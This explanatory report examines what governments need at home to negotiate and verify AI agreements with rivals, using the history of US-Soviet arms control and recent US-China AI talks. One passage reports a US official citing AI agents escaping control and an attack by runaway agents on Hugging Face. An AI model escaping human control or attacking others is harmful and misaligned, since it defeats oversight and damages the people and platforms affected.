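# What governments need at home to negotiate and verify AI agreements with rival states

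## What must a government be able to do at home before it can make a checkable agreement with a rival?

A checkable agreement between rival states is a written bargain about military or technological activity, with terms that let each side find out whether the other is keeping it. Most experience with such bargains comes from arms control, which the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined in 1961 as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less violent and less costly to prepare for. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states in that time. They include the Treaty of Versailles, the Biological Weapons Convention and the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow.

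Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Researchers have drafted far more ambitious agreements, under which the United States and China would limit the training of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Whether either government could make and keep such an agreement depends partly on the other government and partly on its own officials, laws, companies and politics.

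### Why rivals want to check each other

Two rivals may be better off if both hold back, but each can gain at any moment by cheating, and a state can often develop a new capability in secret. A government that holds back while its rival does not may end up worse off than if it had never signed. Vaynman explains that provisions for observing the other side help catch violations more often and sooner, which may also deter cheating.

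Verifying an agreement takes money for satellites and inspectors, and a rival's inspectors may learn things that would help it in a future war. George Shultz, then US secretary of state, told colleagues in February 1988 that they would have to weigh the intrusiveness of the inspections they demanded against the effect on American security. An agreement can be worse than none if it allows too little checking to catch cheating, or so much that it exposes secrets.

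Washington and Moscow wanted to detect militarily significant violations early enough to respond, but they never aimed at perfect detection (Podvig and Woolf, 2019, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*). Paul Nitze, who had advised President Ronald Reagan on arms control, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave him "not perfect confidence, but high confidence".

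### Monitoring, verification and compliance findings

In everyday use, "verification" means the whole process of checking. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, the former US arms control official Ifft separates gathering data from judging what the data mean, and it helps to split the judgement again.

Monitoring is collecting information about what the other side is doing. States do much of it from outside the rival's territory with national technical means, such as satellites and signals interception, which they would run with or without a treaty. On-site inspections, in which inspectors from the other side or an international body visit a declared or suspected site, happen only when an agreement allows them. Verification is using the information to judge whether the other side is keeping the agreement. A compliance finding is a government's formal decision on whether the other side has broken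 it.

A dispute over a Soviet radar illustrates the steps in checking an agreement. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed large early-warning radars only on a country's periphery, facing outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected such a radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Detecting the radar was monitoring, and comparing the site with the treaty text was verification. The US government raised the matter with Soviet officials in 1983, in the commission the two governments had set up for such questions, and included its finding in the State Department's 1984 compliance report. The Soviet government at first offered its own definition of "periphery", but later admitted the violation and returned to compliance.

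Podvig and Woolf doubt that the radar mattered militarily. They also point out that the accusation was useful to the Reagan administration at home, because it had just announced a missile defence programme incompatible with the same treaty. Woolf (2011) argues in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that evaluating evidence is essentially political, because analysts can only narrow the uncertainty, and leaders then decide whether a violation has occurred and whether the risk is acceptable.

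### Nine tasks for one government

The domestic work falls into nine tasks, listed roughly in the order they arise. The tasks overlap, and several continue for as long as the agreement lasts.

1. Fix a mandate. The leader decides what the agreement is for, what the government would give up to get it, and who speaks for the government.
2. Settle a position among departments. The procedure for this is the interagency process, and it can run very late. On 10 September 1987, three months before the signing of the INF Treaty, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued over how much verification to demand.
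3. Supply technical advice. Somebody has to know what a proposed limit would mean in practice and how a cheat might get round it. Many early US-Soviet disputes grew out of vague treaty language.
4. Negotiate. A delegation abroad needs backstopping, the work of officials in the capital who draft its instructions and answer its technical questions.
5. Win legal approval. A US treaty needs two thirds of the Senate, and the president must submit it with a formal assessment of verification, as a former head of the State Department's verification bureau explained in The Foreign Service Journal (2009). A president can avoid that vote with an executive agreement, or make a political commitment, a promise that is not legally binding. Ifft notes that such promises are easier to negotiate, though the public often misses the difference.
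6. Bind one's own companies. Private firms play a much larger part in AI than they did in nuclear weapons, a difference that critics of the comparison stress in the literature reviewed by Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. A government that promises a limit on AI training therefore needs the legal power to make firms report, open their doors and stop.
7. Monitor the rival while hosting its inspectors. Hosting calls for managed access, rules that let inspectors check a site while the host shields unrelated secrets.
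8. Judge compliance. Inspectors under the US-Soviet treaties could report an "ambiguity" but never a "violation", because the judgement might need information from every source. Good data do not settle it alone. DeSutter (2009), who ran that State Department bureau, warned that intrusive checks achieve little when policymakers cannot decide whether an activity is prohibited.
9. Answer a breach. A government can ask for an explanation, press for a correction, offset the military effect or, in the extreme, withdraw.

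In the United States, many offices share these tasks. Negotiators come from several agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency carries out inspections, a State Department centre handles notifications, and intelligence analysts watch for problems. Ifft adds that policymakers tend to pay less attention once an agreement is in force, which makes the last tasks the most likely to be neglected.

### Negotiating with two audiences

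Negotiation and domestic approval constrain each other from the start. The standard account, *Diplomacy and domestic politics* by the political scientist Putnam (1988), describes diplomacy as a two-level game. A leader faces the foreign government at one table and legislators, departments, interest groups and the leader's own advisers at another. A concession that makes sense at one table may be ruinous at the other.

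Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic decision needed to endorse or carry out a deal, with or without a vote. The process need not be democratic. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. The model can therefore apply to Beijing as well as Washington. A government's "win-set" is the set of agreements that would be ratified at home in a simple yes-or-no decision, and two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

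Suppose two countries, North and South, are negotiating a cap on the computing that any one AI training run may use, on a scale from 0 to 100. North leads in AI and wants a high cap, but would accept anything from 40 up. South wants a low cap, but would accept anything up to 80. They could agree on any cap between 40 and 80.

North's legislature must also approve the deal. If a simple majority is enough, it will approve caps of 55 and above, and the range shrinks to 25 units. If the constitution requires two thirds, North needs the votes of warier members who insist on at least 70, and only 10 units remain. If those members insist on at least 85, no deal is possible, even though the two governments still overlap by 40 units.

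Up to a point, the narrowing helps North, because South cannot hope for 60 once it knows that North's legislature would reject it. American negotiators used the same tactic over the Panama Canal, warning the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. But a leader can misjudge the votes, sign at 60 and then fail to win the legislature's approval. Putnam calls this "involuntary defection", and the other side may find it hard to distinguish from bad faith. Fear of it can prevent an agreement that both leaders want.

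Domestic division sometimes helps governments reach an agreement. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, Germany, Japan and the United States each promised measures that a minority in its own government already favoured but could not have pushed through without foreign pressure. Putnam expects this to happen less in arms talks, where few people complain that a treaty cuts the enemy's forces too deeply. The dispute in those talks is usually between hawks, who favour confrontation with the rival, and doves, who favour compromise, and strong hawks make agreement harder.

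Vaynman, by contrast, argues that upheaval inside a rival state can make agreement more likely, because an opponent long presumed hostile might now be willing to cooperate, and heavy inspection protects against the chance that it is not. In late 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and Republican losses in the midterm elections. The INF Treaty followed a year later. The two accounts are compatible because uncertainty about a rival's politics can make an agreement worth attempting even when a leader's doubts about their own legislature limit what they can safely sign.

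### Three kinds of AI agreement

The simplest kind of agreement is an incident warning channel, like the one Trump and Xi agreed on, in which each government promises to tell the other about serious AI incidents. To keep that promise, a government needs a way to learn of incidents from its own companies and an official with authority to report them. The other side can check very little, because if it hears nothing, it can't tell whether there was no incident or somebody hid one.

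Common safety tests require more of a government. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging methods is fairly easy, but relying on each other's results is harder because each side must know that the model tested is the model in use and that the test gives away no secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that a secure test of the right model may still fail to measure the property that matters.

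The hardest kind of agreement limits training or compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI model). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an extreme version, in which the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that surpasses human intelligence, and each verifies compliance independently. Inspectors could count chips in data centres as soon as governments let them in, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that most verification methods need years of research before they can be used.

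Some analysts think the third kind is out of reach. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that China would not accept meaningful limits while it believes it can catch up, and that nobody could verify them if it did. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* objects that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, a unit that both sides can count. Scher and Thiergart propose counting chips and chip-hours, and judge that verification is probably feasible for many agreements even at short notice. But they assume strong political will and some cooperation from the monitored country, and the Council's analysis denies that either exists. Neither objection counts for much against a warning channel, because it doesn't limit what either side can do.

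The table infers what each kind would ask of a government from the obligations it would create.

| Task | Incident warning channel | Common safety tests | Limits on training or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a mandate | Decide what counts as serious | Decide which risks to test for | Decide what to limit and what to trade for it |
| Settle a position among departments | Light | Needed, especially on secrecy | Needed, with the leader settling disputes |
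| Supply technical advice | Enough to recognise an incident | Central | Central, before and after signing |
| Negotiate | Short text | Technical working groups | Full delegation with backstopping |
| Win legal approval | Usually the executive alone | New law if tests become compulsory | Probably the legislature |
| Bind one's own companies | Duty to report incidents | Access to models before release | Access to chips and data centres, power to stop a run |
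| Monitor the rival and host its inspectors | Hardly at all | Only if each side relies on the other's results | Essential |
| Judge compliance | Rarely possible | Partly | Essential |
| Answer a breach | Complain or close the channel | Stop sharing | Prepared responses, up to withdrawal |

Even the first column requires some expertise. A US-China AI channel opened in Geneva in 2024 but did not survive the change of US administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Dialogue* attributes this mainly to its staffing by generalist diplomats and security officials, who had no institution behind them with both technical capacity and authority over frontier models.

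### What has to come first

A government does not need all nine capacities on the day it signs. The United States and Russia signed the New START nuclear treaty on 8 April 2010, the US Senate approved it in December, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. The two governments therefore had ten months for work they did not have to finish before signing. Experience can also carry over from one agreement to the next. Both New START delegations included people who had served as inspectors under the original START treaty, and Woolf credits them with helping to adapt the earlier treaty's verification rules.

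Governments have no earlier AI treaty to borrow from, and opinions differ on how much preparation can wait. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* proposes starting with easy information sharing and working up to technical cooperation. *The Closing Window* (2026) also favours early exchanges, for instance on the locations of major data centres, but recommends that governments start tracking AI hardware now so that a later limit stays possible. A shock might speed up cooperation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the aftermath of the Cuban Missile Crisis and of the attacks of 11 September 2001 as times when states cooperated fairly quickly in response to great danger, but cautions that states may still refuse to cooperate without verification. Even if political will formed within weeks, developing secure chips and training inspectors would take longer.

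The historical evidence therefore needs to show, for each task, whether governments had the capacity before they signed, completed it by entry into force, or built it only once the agreement was running.

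## How did Washington and Moscow staff their nuclear negotiations?

In September 1961 President John F. Kennedy signed the law creating a permanent Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), eleven years before the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their strategic nuclear weapons. In the 1950s Washington had usually put together a new team for each disarmament conference, and the team often left before government departments had settled their differences. Kennedy and Congress wanted an office that would keep working between conferences.

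The law made ACDA responsible for doing research, preparing and managing negotiations, informing the public and helping to run any inspection system a treaty might create. The State Department had few people who understood missiles. The Defense Department had many, but it also bought the missiles and would have to give some up. ACDA could employ scientists and lawyers whose careers depended on neither department. Its director worked under the secretary of state but could also advise the president directly, so an argument for arms control could reach the White House even if both departments disliked it.

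The agency could also raise ideas before formal talks began. On 16 January 1964, its first director, William Foster, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, over lunch that both countries could do without large missile defences, which would cost the United States at least $15 to $20 billion. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) traces the later talks back to that conversation. Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation to the START nuclear talks from 1989, recalls that Soviet leaders at first rejected the idea because they considered defence moral and offence immoral. The two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972.

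But ACDA had no voters, contractors or armed service behind it, and a president could ignore it. In the 1980s, lawyers at the State and Defense Departments reinterpreted the ABM Treaty to allow Ronald Reagan's space-based missile defences. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, their interpretation remained official policy under George H. W. Bush, and ACDA restored the traditional interpretation only after Bill Clinton took office.

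### Preparing the American position

The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. In May 1972 it produced the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on certain offensive missile launchers.

American officials spent much of 1969 arguing with one another. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the State Department wanted to open with a comprehensive proposal, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a narrow one, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*. At another Review Group meeting, officials agreed to examine, for each option, how easily Moscow could cheat, which violations would matter and what the United States could do if it detected one.

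In July 1969 the White House set up the Verification Panel, chaired by Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser. The panel first asked whether the United States could monitor Soviet forces under an agreement, and it grew into the main forum for every technical question in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). It had met nearly fifty times by October 1972, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the SALT documents. The CIA's *Verification Panel Meeting* (1970) lists officials from the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the attorney general and a White House scientist among those present on 8 December 1970.

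A working group prepared the analysis. When it reported in October 1969, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard objected that its estimate of American and Soviet deaths did not match the nuclear war plan (National Security Archive, *Verification Panel Meeting*, 1969). American officials were better off having this argument in Washington than in front of the Soviet delegation.

Gerard Smith, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), led the U.S. delegation. The main departments each had a representative, including Paul Nitze for the Defense Department. In Washington, the Verification Panel and the National Security Council debated a question, Nixon decided it, and the delegation received written instructions, seventeen sets of them by October 1972. The delegates then reported what the Soviet side had said and asked for new authority if they needed it, which began the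 process again.

Washington could refuse its delegation's requests. In 1970 the United States proposed to ban the testing and deployment, but not the production, of MIRVs, multiple warheads that ride on one missile and strike separate targets. The United States had already tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not, so only the Americans could have stockpiled them. A former US official told the broadcaster WGBH that the delegation asked permission to add a production ban and Washington said no. Soviet negotiators later told Raymond Garthoff, a member of Smith's delegation, that Moscow had not yet decided its position on MIRVs. Garthoff concluded, in an interview published by the National Security Archive, that nobody will ever know whether a ban was possible.

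### Kissinger and Dobrynin go around the delegations

The talks were stuck by the end of 1970. Nixon wanted to limit missile defences and offensive missiles together, because he thought the planned American defence system was his best means of slowing the Soviet missile build-up. Moscow formally proposed to limit defences first, and some US officials agreed. Nixon and Kissinger suspected their own officials of leaking and of wanting to settle for too little. Nixon also wanted the credit for himself rather than for Smith or the State Department.

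They therefore used a back channel between Kissinger and Dobrynin. Garrity and Mahan reconstruct the episode in *Nixon and Arms Control* using Nixon's secret tapes. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger went to the Soviet embassy and offered an ABM agreement if Moscow would stop starting new land-based intercontinental missiles while the two sides negotiated limits on offensive weapons. A proposal on submarine missiles would follow. Dobrynin brought back the Politburo's agreement in principle in February, and Moscow accepted the basic terms in late April. Smith, Secretary of State William Rogers and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird did not know that the channel existed.

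The secrecy caused trouble in early May. Smith's Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, described a possible deal at a dinner in Vienna and then for five hours on a boat trip. The deal closely resembled Kissinger's offer, but Smith had never seen that offer, so he took the deal for a new Soviet proposal and wanted to answer it. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reproduces the 11 May telephone call in which Kissinger complained to Dobrynin. Kissinger said he could not tell American officials that Smith had misunderstood, "because no one knows I have talked with you". Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to make an offer and that the Soviet delegation knew nothing of the private talks either.

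Kissinger told Smith about the breakthrough on 19 May, and Nixon announced it on television the next day. The two governments would concentrate that year on an ABM agreement and would agree on some limits to offensive weapons alongside it.

That was a real gain after more than a year of deadlock. State Department historians write in the Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985) that the administration considered it a considerable Soviet concession, since Moscow had wanted to conclude an ABM treaty first. Garthoff accepts that the channel found a new basis for agreement but argues that the delegations could have done the same if their governments had let them explore the same terms. He was defending his own colleagues, and his claim can't be tested. The bargain also didn't firmly settle the order of the negotiations. Kissinger failed to get the word "simultaneously" into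 the Soviet premier's letter, and within days the Soviet delegation was saying that it would turn to offensive weapons only after finishing the ABM agreement.

### The missing submarines

Missiles on submarines caused the larger problem. The State Department historians write that Kissinger, for unclear reasons, did not stress including them in the talks leading up to the May announcement, and that this later led to considerable extra negotiation. The subject had become harder by February 1972, when, according to a record of their conversation, Dobrynin warned Kissinger that a new American submarine programme would make a freeze look like a way to stop Soviet construction while the United States prepared its own.

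By May the negotiators were discussing a Soviet ceiling of 62 modern submarines with 950 missile launchers. The Soviet Union would have to dismantle older launchers as it built up to that level, and how many depended on the starting count. If each new launcher replaced an old one, Moscow would have to give up 210 old launchers to reach 950 from a starting count of 740, but only 182 from a count of 768.

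On 21 May, the day before Nixon's summit with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev opened in Moscow, Kissinger was still disputing the number of submarines. In his backchannel message to Smith, he rejected a Soviet figure of 48 modern boats, said the true number was about 41 to 43, and explained that Congress would expect the Soviet Union to retire some older ones. Smith replied with a set of conditions for one of these disputes, saying they were easier to state than to turn into treaty language and were the best he could do in the time. Kissinger then bargained over the counts in Moscow while the delegation that specialised in them was in Helsinki. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations* records that at one point he offered to show a Soviet deputy minister the delegation's latest draft, which left out all the numbers.

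The final article, in the text reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), limits each side to the submarine launchers "operational and under construction" on the day of signing, plus replacements. The limit could work only if both sides agreed on what was under construction, and they had to put figures in a separate protocol. After the summit, Nixon and Brezhnev were still exchanging messages about how the agreements applied in practice.

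The back channel was only partly to blame, because half-built submarines are hard to count and any negotiator would have had to argue about them. But much the same thing happened two years later, when President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline of the next treaty at Vladivostok. In the Los Angeles Times' *START With the Lesson of Vladivostok*, an American official who had prepared half a dozen issues for decision recalls waiting days to learn the outcome, which arrived as a single page typed by the Soviets. The two governments then disagreed over whether the deal covered American cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber called the Backfire.

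### The 1973 clear-out

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, attacked the Interim Agreement for allowing the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States, and he also criticized how the administration had negotiated it. At a closed hearing in July 1972, published in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *International Negotiation* (1973), he questioned William Van Cleave, who had advised the delegation on behalf of the defense secretary's office.

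Van Cleave argued that the American departments "negotiated with ourselves", making so many compromises in Washington that the delegation arrived with a nearly final position and little left to trade. In his view, they also favoured proposals they expected Moscow to accept. He doubted that the huge analytical effort of 1969 had helped much at the summit, given how simple the final agreements were. His criticism applied to the whole interagency process, which included the Pentagon as much as ACDA.

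The damage was greatest at ACDA, where Smith left in early 1973 and most of the senior officials who had worked with him on SALT soon followed. The White House cut the agency's budget and appointed a more sceptical director, Fred Iklé. Lieutenant General Royal Allison, who had represented the Joint Chiefs on the delegation and whom Jackson distrusted, also lost his post. Nixon put a career diplomat, U. Alexis Johnson, in charge of the next round of talks, so the head of ACDA no longer led them.

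The purge of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) removed people who knew the agreements best, partly over submarine terms that Kissinger had negotiated without them. The agency survived, and when Jimmy Carter became president, he made Paul Warnke both its director and chief negotiator. Warnke briefed senators alongside the secretary of state, as recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978).

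### How Moscow settled its position

The Soviet Union never had an agency like ACDA. In 1969, the year the talks began, the Politburo set up a commission to supervise them, known as the "Big Five". Its staff work was done by "the Five", an interagency working group from the Communist Party's Central Committee, the Foreign Ministry, the Defence Ministry, the commission in charge of military industry, and the KGB. The people who built and operated the missiles therefore helped prepare every instruction to the negotiators. Savel'yev and Detinov, who took part in this system until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, describe it in *The Big Five* (1995).

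The Soviet military also controlled what civilian negotiators knew about Soviet weapons. Early in SALT I, Semenov, who had been a deputy foreign minister for a decade, mixed up the huge Soviet SS-9 missile and the much smaller American Minuteman. Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer on his delegation, corrected him in front of the Americans. Ogarkov later asked an American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet weapons, because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues". *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (Allison 1974) recounts the incident. Years later, a former Soviet ambassador described the same secrecy to American officials, in a transcript published by the National Security Archive. Moscow would instruct him not to compromise on a point but not tell him what it really wanted, and colleagues at home sometimes asked him to find things out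 from the Americans.

By the time of START, Soviet diplomats knew more, but they still had to win over their own government. Nazarkin found it as hard to agree on instructions within the Five as to negotiate with the Americans, though he thought the process necessary for balanced decisions. At a meeting of the Big Five on 30 March 1990, Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary for defence, questioned whether the Soviet Union needed the treaty. He then cited a Washington Post article about Soviet concessions as proof that the treaty served only the Americans. Mikhail Gorbachev had to overrule him.

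A minister who met his counterpart without experts could undo weeks of work. In October 1990 the US secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister agreed that the Soviet Union could replace silos for its heaviest missiles. Days later the US defense secretary, Dick Cheney, asked his Soviet counterpart, Dmitry Yazov, why Moscow wanted to do so. Yazov had no arms control specialists with him and said there were no such plans. Cheney went home saying that the Russians had deceived the secretary of state, and two Soviet ministers had to send a joint letter to repair the damage.

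American negotiators had similar trouble. Nazarkin cites an account in which the White House repeatedly rejected his counterpart Richard Burt's tentative deals. In July 1991 the last questions were too purely military for the two delegations to settle, and the deputy chiefs of staff could not settle them either. Nazarkin and Burt's successor, Linton Brooks, went through these questions at an Independence Day reception and arranged for the two top commanders to meet. The treaty was ready for signature by the end of the month.

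Russia did not keep the Soviet system. Podvig (2002), in *Who is in Charge?*, found that Russia had no formal mechanism for arms control decisions when it negotiated the Moscow Treaty of 2002. President Vladimir Putin decided almost everything, and the Foreign Ministry worked on wording. Less than two weeks before the summit, a senior officer on the Russian military delegation still expected limits on the American ability to put stored warheads back on missiles, but the treaty contained none. Podvig thought that this informal arrangement could manage a modest treaty quickly but would serve Russia badly over time.

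### From an agency to half a bureau

Congress abolished ACDA as an independent agency in 1999 and moved its work into the State Department. Three bureaus there divided up arms control, nonproliferation (keeping weapons from states and groups that lack them), and verification and compliance. A new under secretary oversaw them and an existing bureau for military affairs.

Five years later the department's inspector general found that the arms control bureau had too little to do, the nonproliferation bureau had too much, and all three duplicated one another's work. The inspector general recommended merging the first two and narrowing the role of the verification bureau. The Arms Control Association's *State Department Reorganization Approved* quotes former Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and John Holum, ACDA's last director, who implied that the arms control bureau was idle because President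 George W. Bush had little interest in arms control. They wrote that playing down the work was less serious than "disabling ourselves from ever pursuing it."

Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice merged the two bureaus in 2005 but enlarged the verification bureau, contrary to the inspector general's advice. According to *Reorganization Run Amok*, a hostile account from the Arms Control Association, the merged bureau opened on 13 September without a plan for carrying out the merger and with no staff in three of its offices. The account also reports that political appointees passed over officials with more than twenty years' experience when filling leading posts, and that many career staff left. It blames the original quarrels on interference by the other two bureaus and argues that senior officials could have stopped this without a merger.

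In 2010 the Obama administration moved several offices into the verification bureau and renamed it the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. Senator Richard Lugar objected to combining negotiation and verification. A bureau that negotiates an agreement may be reluctant to find that the agreement is failing.

The latest merger came in July 2025, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio combined the two remaining bureaus into the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. A separate new Bureau of Emerging Threats took on AI and other technologies. The law gave Rubio fairly wide discretion. At a hearing that March, recorded in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Arms Control, International Security, and U.S. Assistance to Europe* (2025), the subcommittee chairman pointed out that the law protected only one assistant secretary's post in the two bureaus.

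Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary responsible, defended the merger to the Senate in March 2026. In his written statement, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, he calls the merger long overdue because the old bureaus were often at odds, and says their work now fits together. He credits the merged bureau with agreements on civil nuclear power, tighter visa checks and action against illicit shipments, nearly all of which is nonproliferation work. He reports contacts with other nuclear states about arms control but no agreement with a rival, so his list is weak evidence that the bureau could negotiate one.

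Current and former officials warn that one assistant secretary will have less time for each subject, and that staff cuts and retirements could deplete specialised knowledge (Kimball, 2025, *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*). William Keating, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee, called the career staff's expertise irreplaceable.

In *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*, former officials Schwartz and Wier (2025) agree with DiNanno that going from two assistant secretaries to one will do no harm. They share the critics' view of staffing, and argue that money and staff matter far more. They point out that in 2024 the under secretary's own office was much smaller than those of the other policy under secretaries. Presidents of both parties had also given important negotiations to special envoys, who sometimes ignored the department's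 specialists.

### Does it take a dedicated agency?

SALT I seems at first to show that a government does not need a dedicated agency to negotiate arms control. Kissinger broke the deadlock by bypassing Gerard Smith, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), and the Soviet Union negotiated the same treaties without an equivalent agency. New START is further evidence, because Rose Gottemoeller negotiated it for the United States in 2009 and 2010 as an assistant secretary of state, a decade after ACDA was abolished.

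Kissinger relied on staff work in his talks with Dobrynin. By January 1971 he had chaired the Verification Panel for a year and a half, and he knew which limits the United States could monitor and what each department would accept. He and Dobrynin settled only an outline. Kissinger told Smith in May that the delegation would have to work out the details, and it spent the next year doing so. The ABM Treaty, which the delegations mostly drafted, stayed in force for thirty years. The submarine terms, which Kissinger negotiated himself, caused confusion before and after the summit. Offensive weapons were harder to limit, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it suggests that a leader's envoy can replace a delegation in negotiating the opening bargain but not in drafting the text.

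Unlike a panel or a bureau, an independent agency can keep arguing for agreements when the rest of the government has lost interest, as ACDA did under Foster in 1964. Its record under Nixon and Reagan suggests that such advocacy has little effect on a determined president.

The case for keeping experienced people is stronger. Governments can evidently create committees quickly, since both superpowers set up their main coordinating bodies in 1969, within a year of the first session. But they cannot quickly replace people with twenty years of experience. Critics of the 2005 merger feared it would cripple later talks with Russia. New START suggests they were too pessimistic, but its delegations still included former START inspectors. Washington and Moscow have signed no nuclear arms treaty since, so younger officials have had no such negotiation to learn from.

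## Who speaks for Washington and Beijing on AI, and what have they agreed?

Diplomats led the first US-China talks on AI, in 2024, and trade negotiators lead the current ones. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue, to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the US Treasury secretary, they have also agreed to keep humans involved in other major military decisions. Neither government has publicly announced a way to verify these commitments.

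### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A senior director from the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy, led the American delegation with the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, rather than the ministry's arms control department. According to a paper on the talks from Asia Society, an American institute, each government's choice of department is likely to show how it understands the problem. In 2024 neither government treated AI mainly as an arms control issue.

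In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 Asia Society still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It was easy to reach because it required no new office, report or inspection. It is also nearly impossible to verify, since satellite images can show missile silos but not whether an officer or a computer program controls the decision to fire.

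Donald Trump and Xi revived the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China's government listed an AI dialogue among the formal results, but Washington issued no matching statement. Asia Society took the difference as an early sign that the two governments were unequally prepared. It could also just mean that the White House had not decided how much it wanted from the talks.

### Trade negotiators take over

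The AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations, which already had leaders on both sides. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on a May 2025 trade agreement named Vice Premier He Lifeng as China's representative, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as the American representatives. The same three met in New York on 20 September 2026, and their teams discussed AI as well as trade, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism.

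Bessent and He agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI incidents, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC. Bessent hoped to start work on protocols that would give both sides a shared understanding of the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control and non-state attackers. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* also reports his view that AI companies must answer for their products. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for an attack by runaway agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an incident shows how much an emergency line would depend on private firms, because a government cannot warn its rival about something its own companies have not told it.

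Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. He and Trump endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel, and their governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

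The two presidents met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and called this a very important result. In the interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), his description of the agreement varied from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", and later to launching a "major military operation".

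Those phrases would lead to very different agreements. A rule about any military decision could cover air defences that must react to a missile within seconds. A rule about launching major operations would change little, because political leaders and generals already make those decisions. Negotiators who wanted a checkable text would have to choose between these meanings and then define involvement. For example, an officer who approves a computer-generated list of targets is involved, but may not have exercised much judgement.

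### How the two governments' accounts differ

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes and summarises the White House fact sheet on the September results. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version. For Shenzhen, the table pairs Bessent's interview with Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on its website.

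| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), a term both sides agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Dialogue (September) | On risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November | On risks and benefits, with the next round in November |
| Incident channel (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI-related incidents" |
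| Human control (November) | Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions | Xi said AI must always remain under human control |

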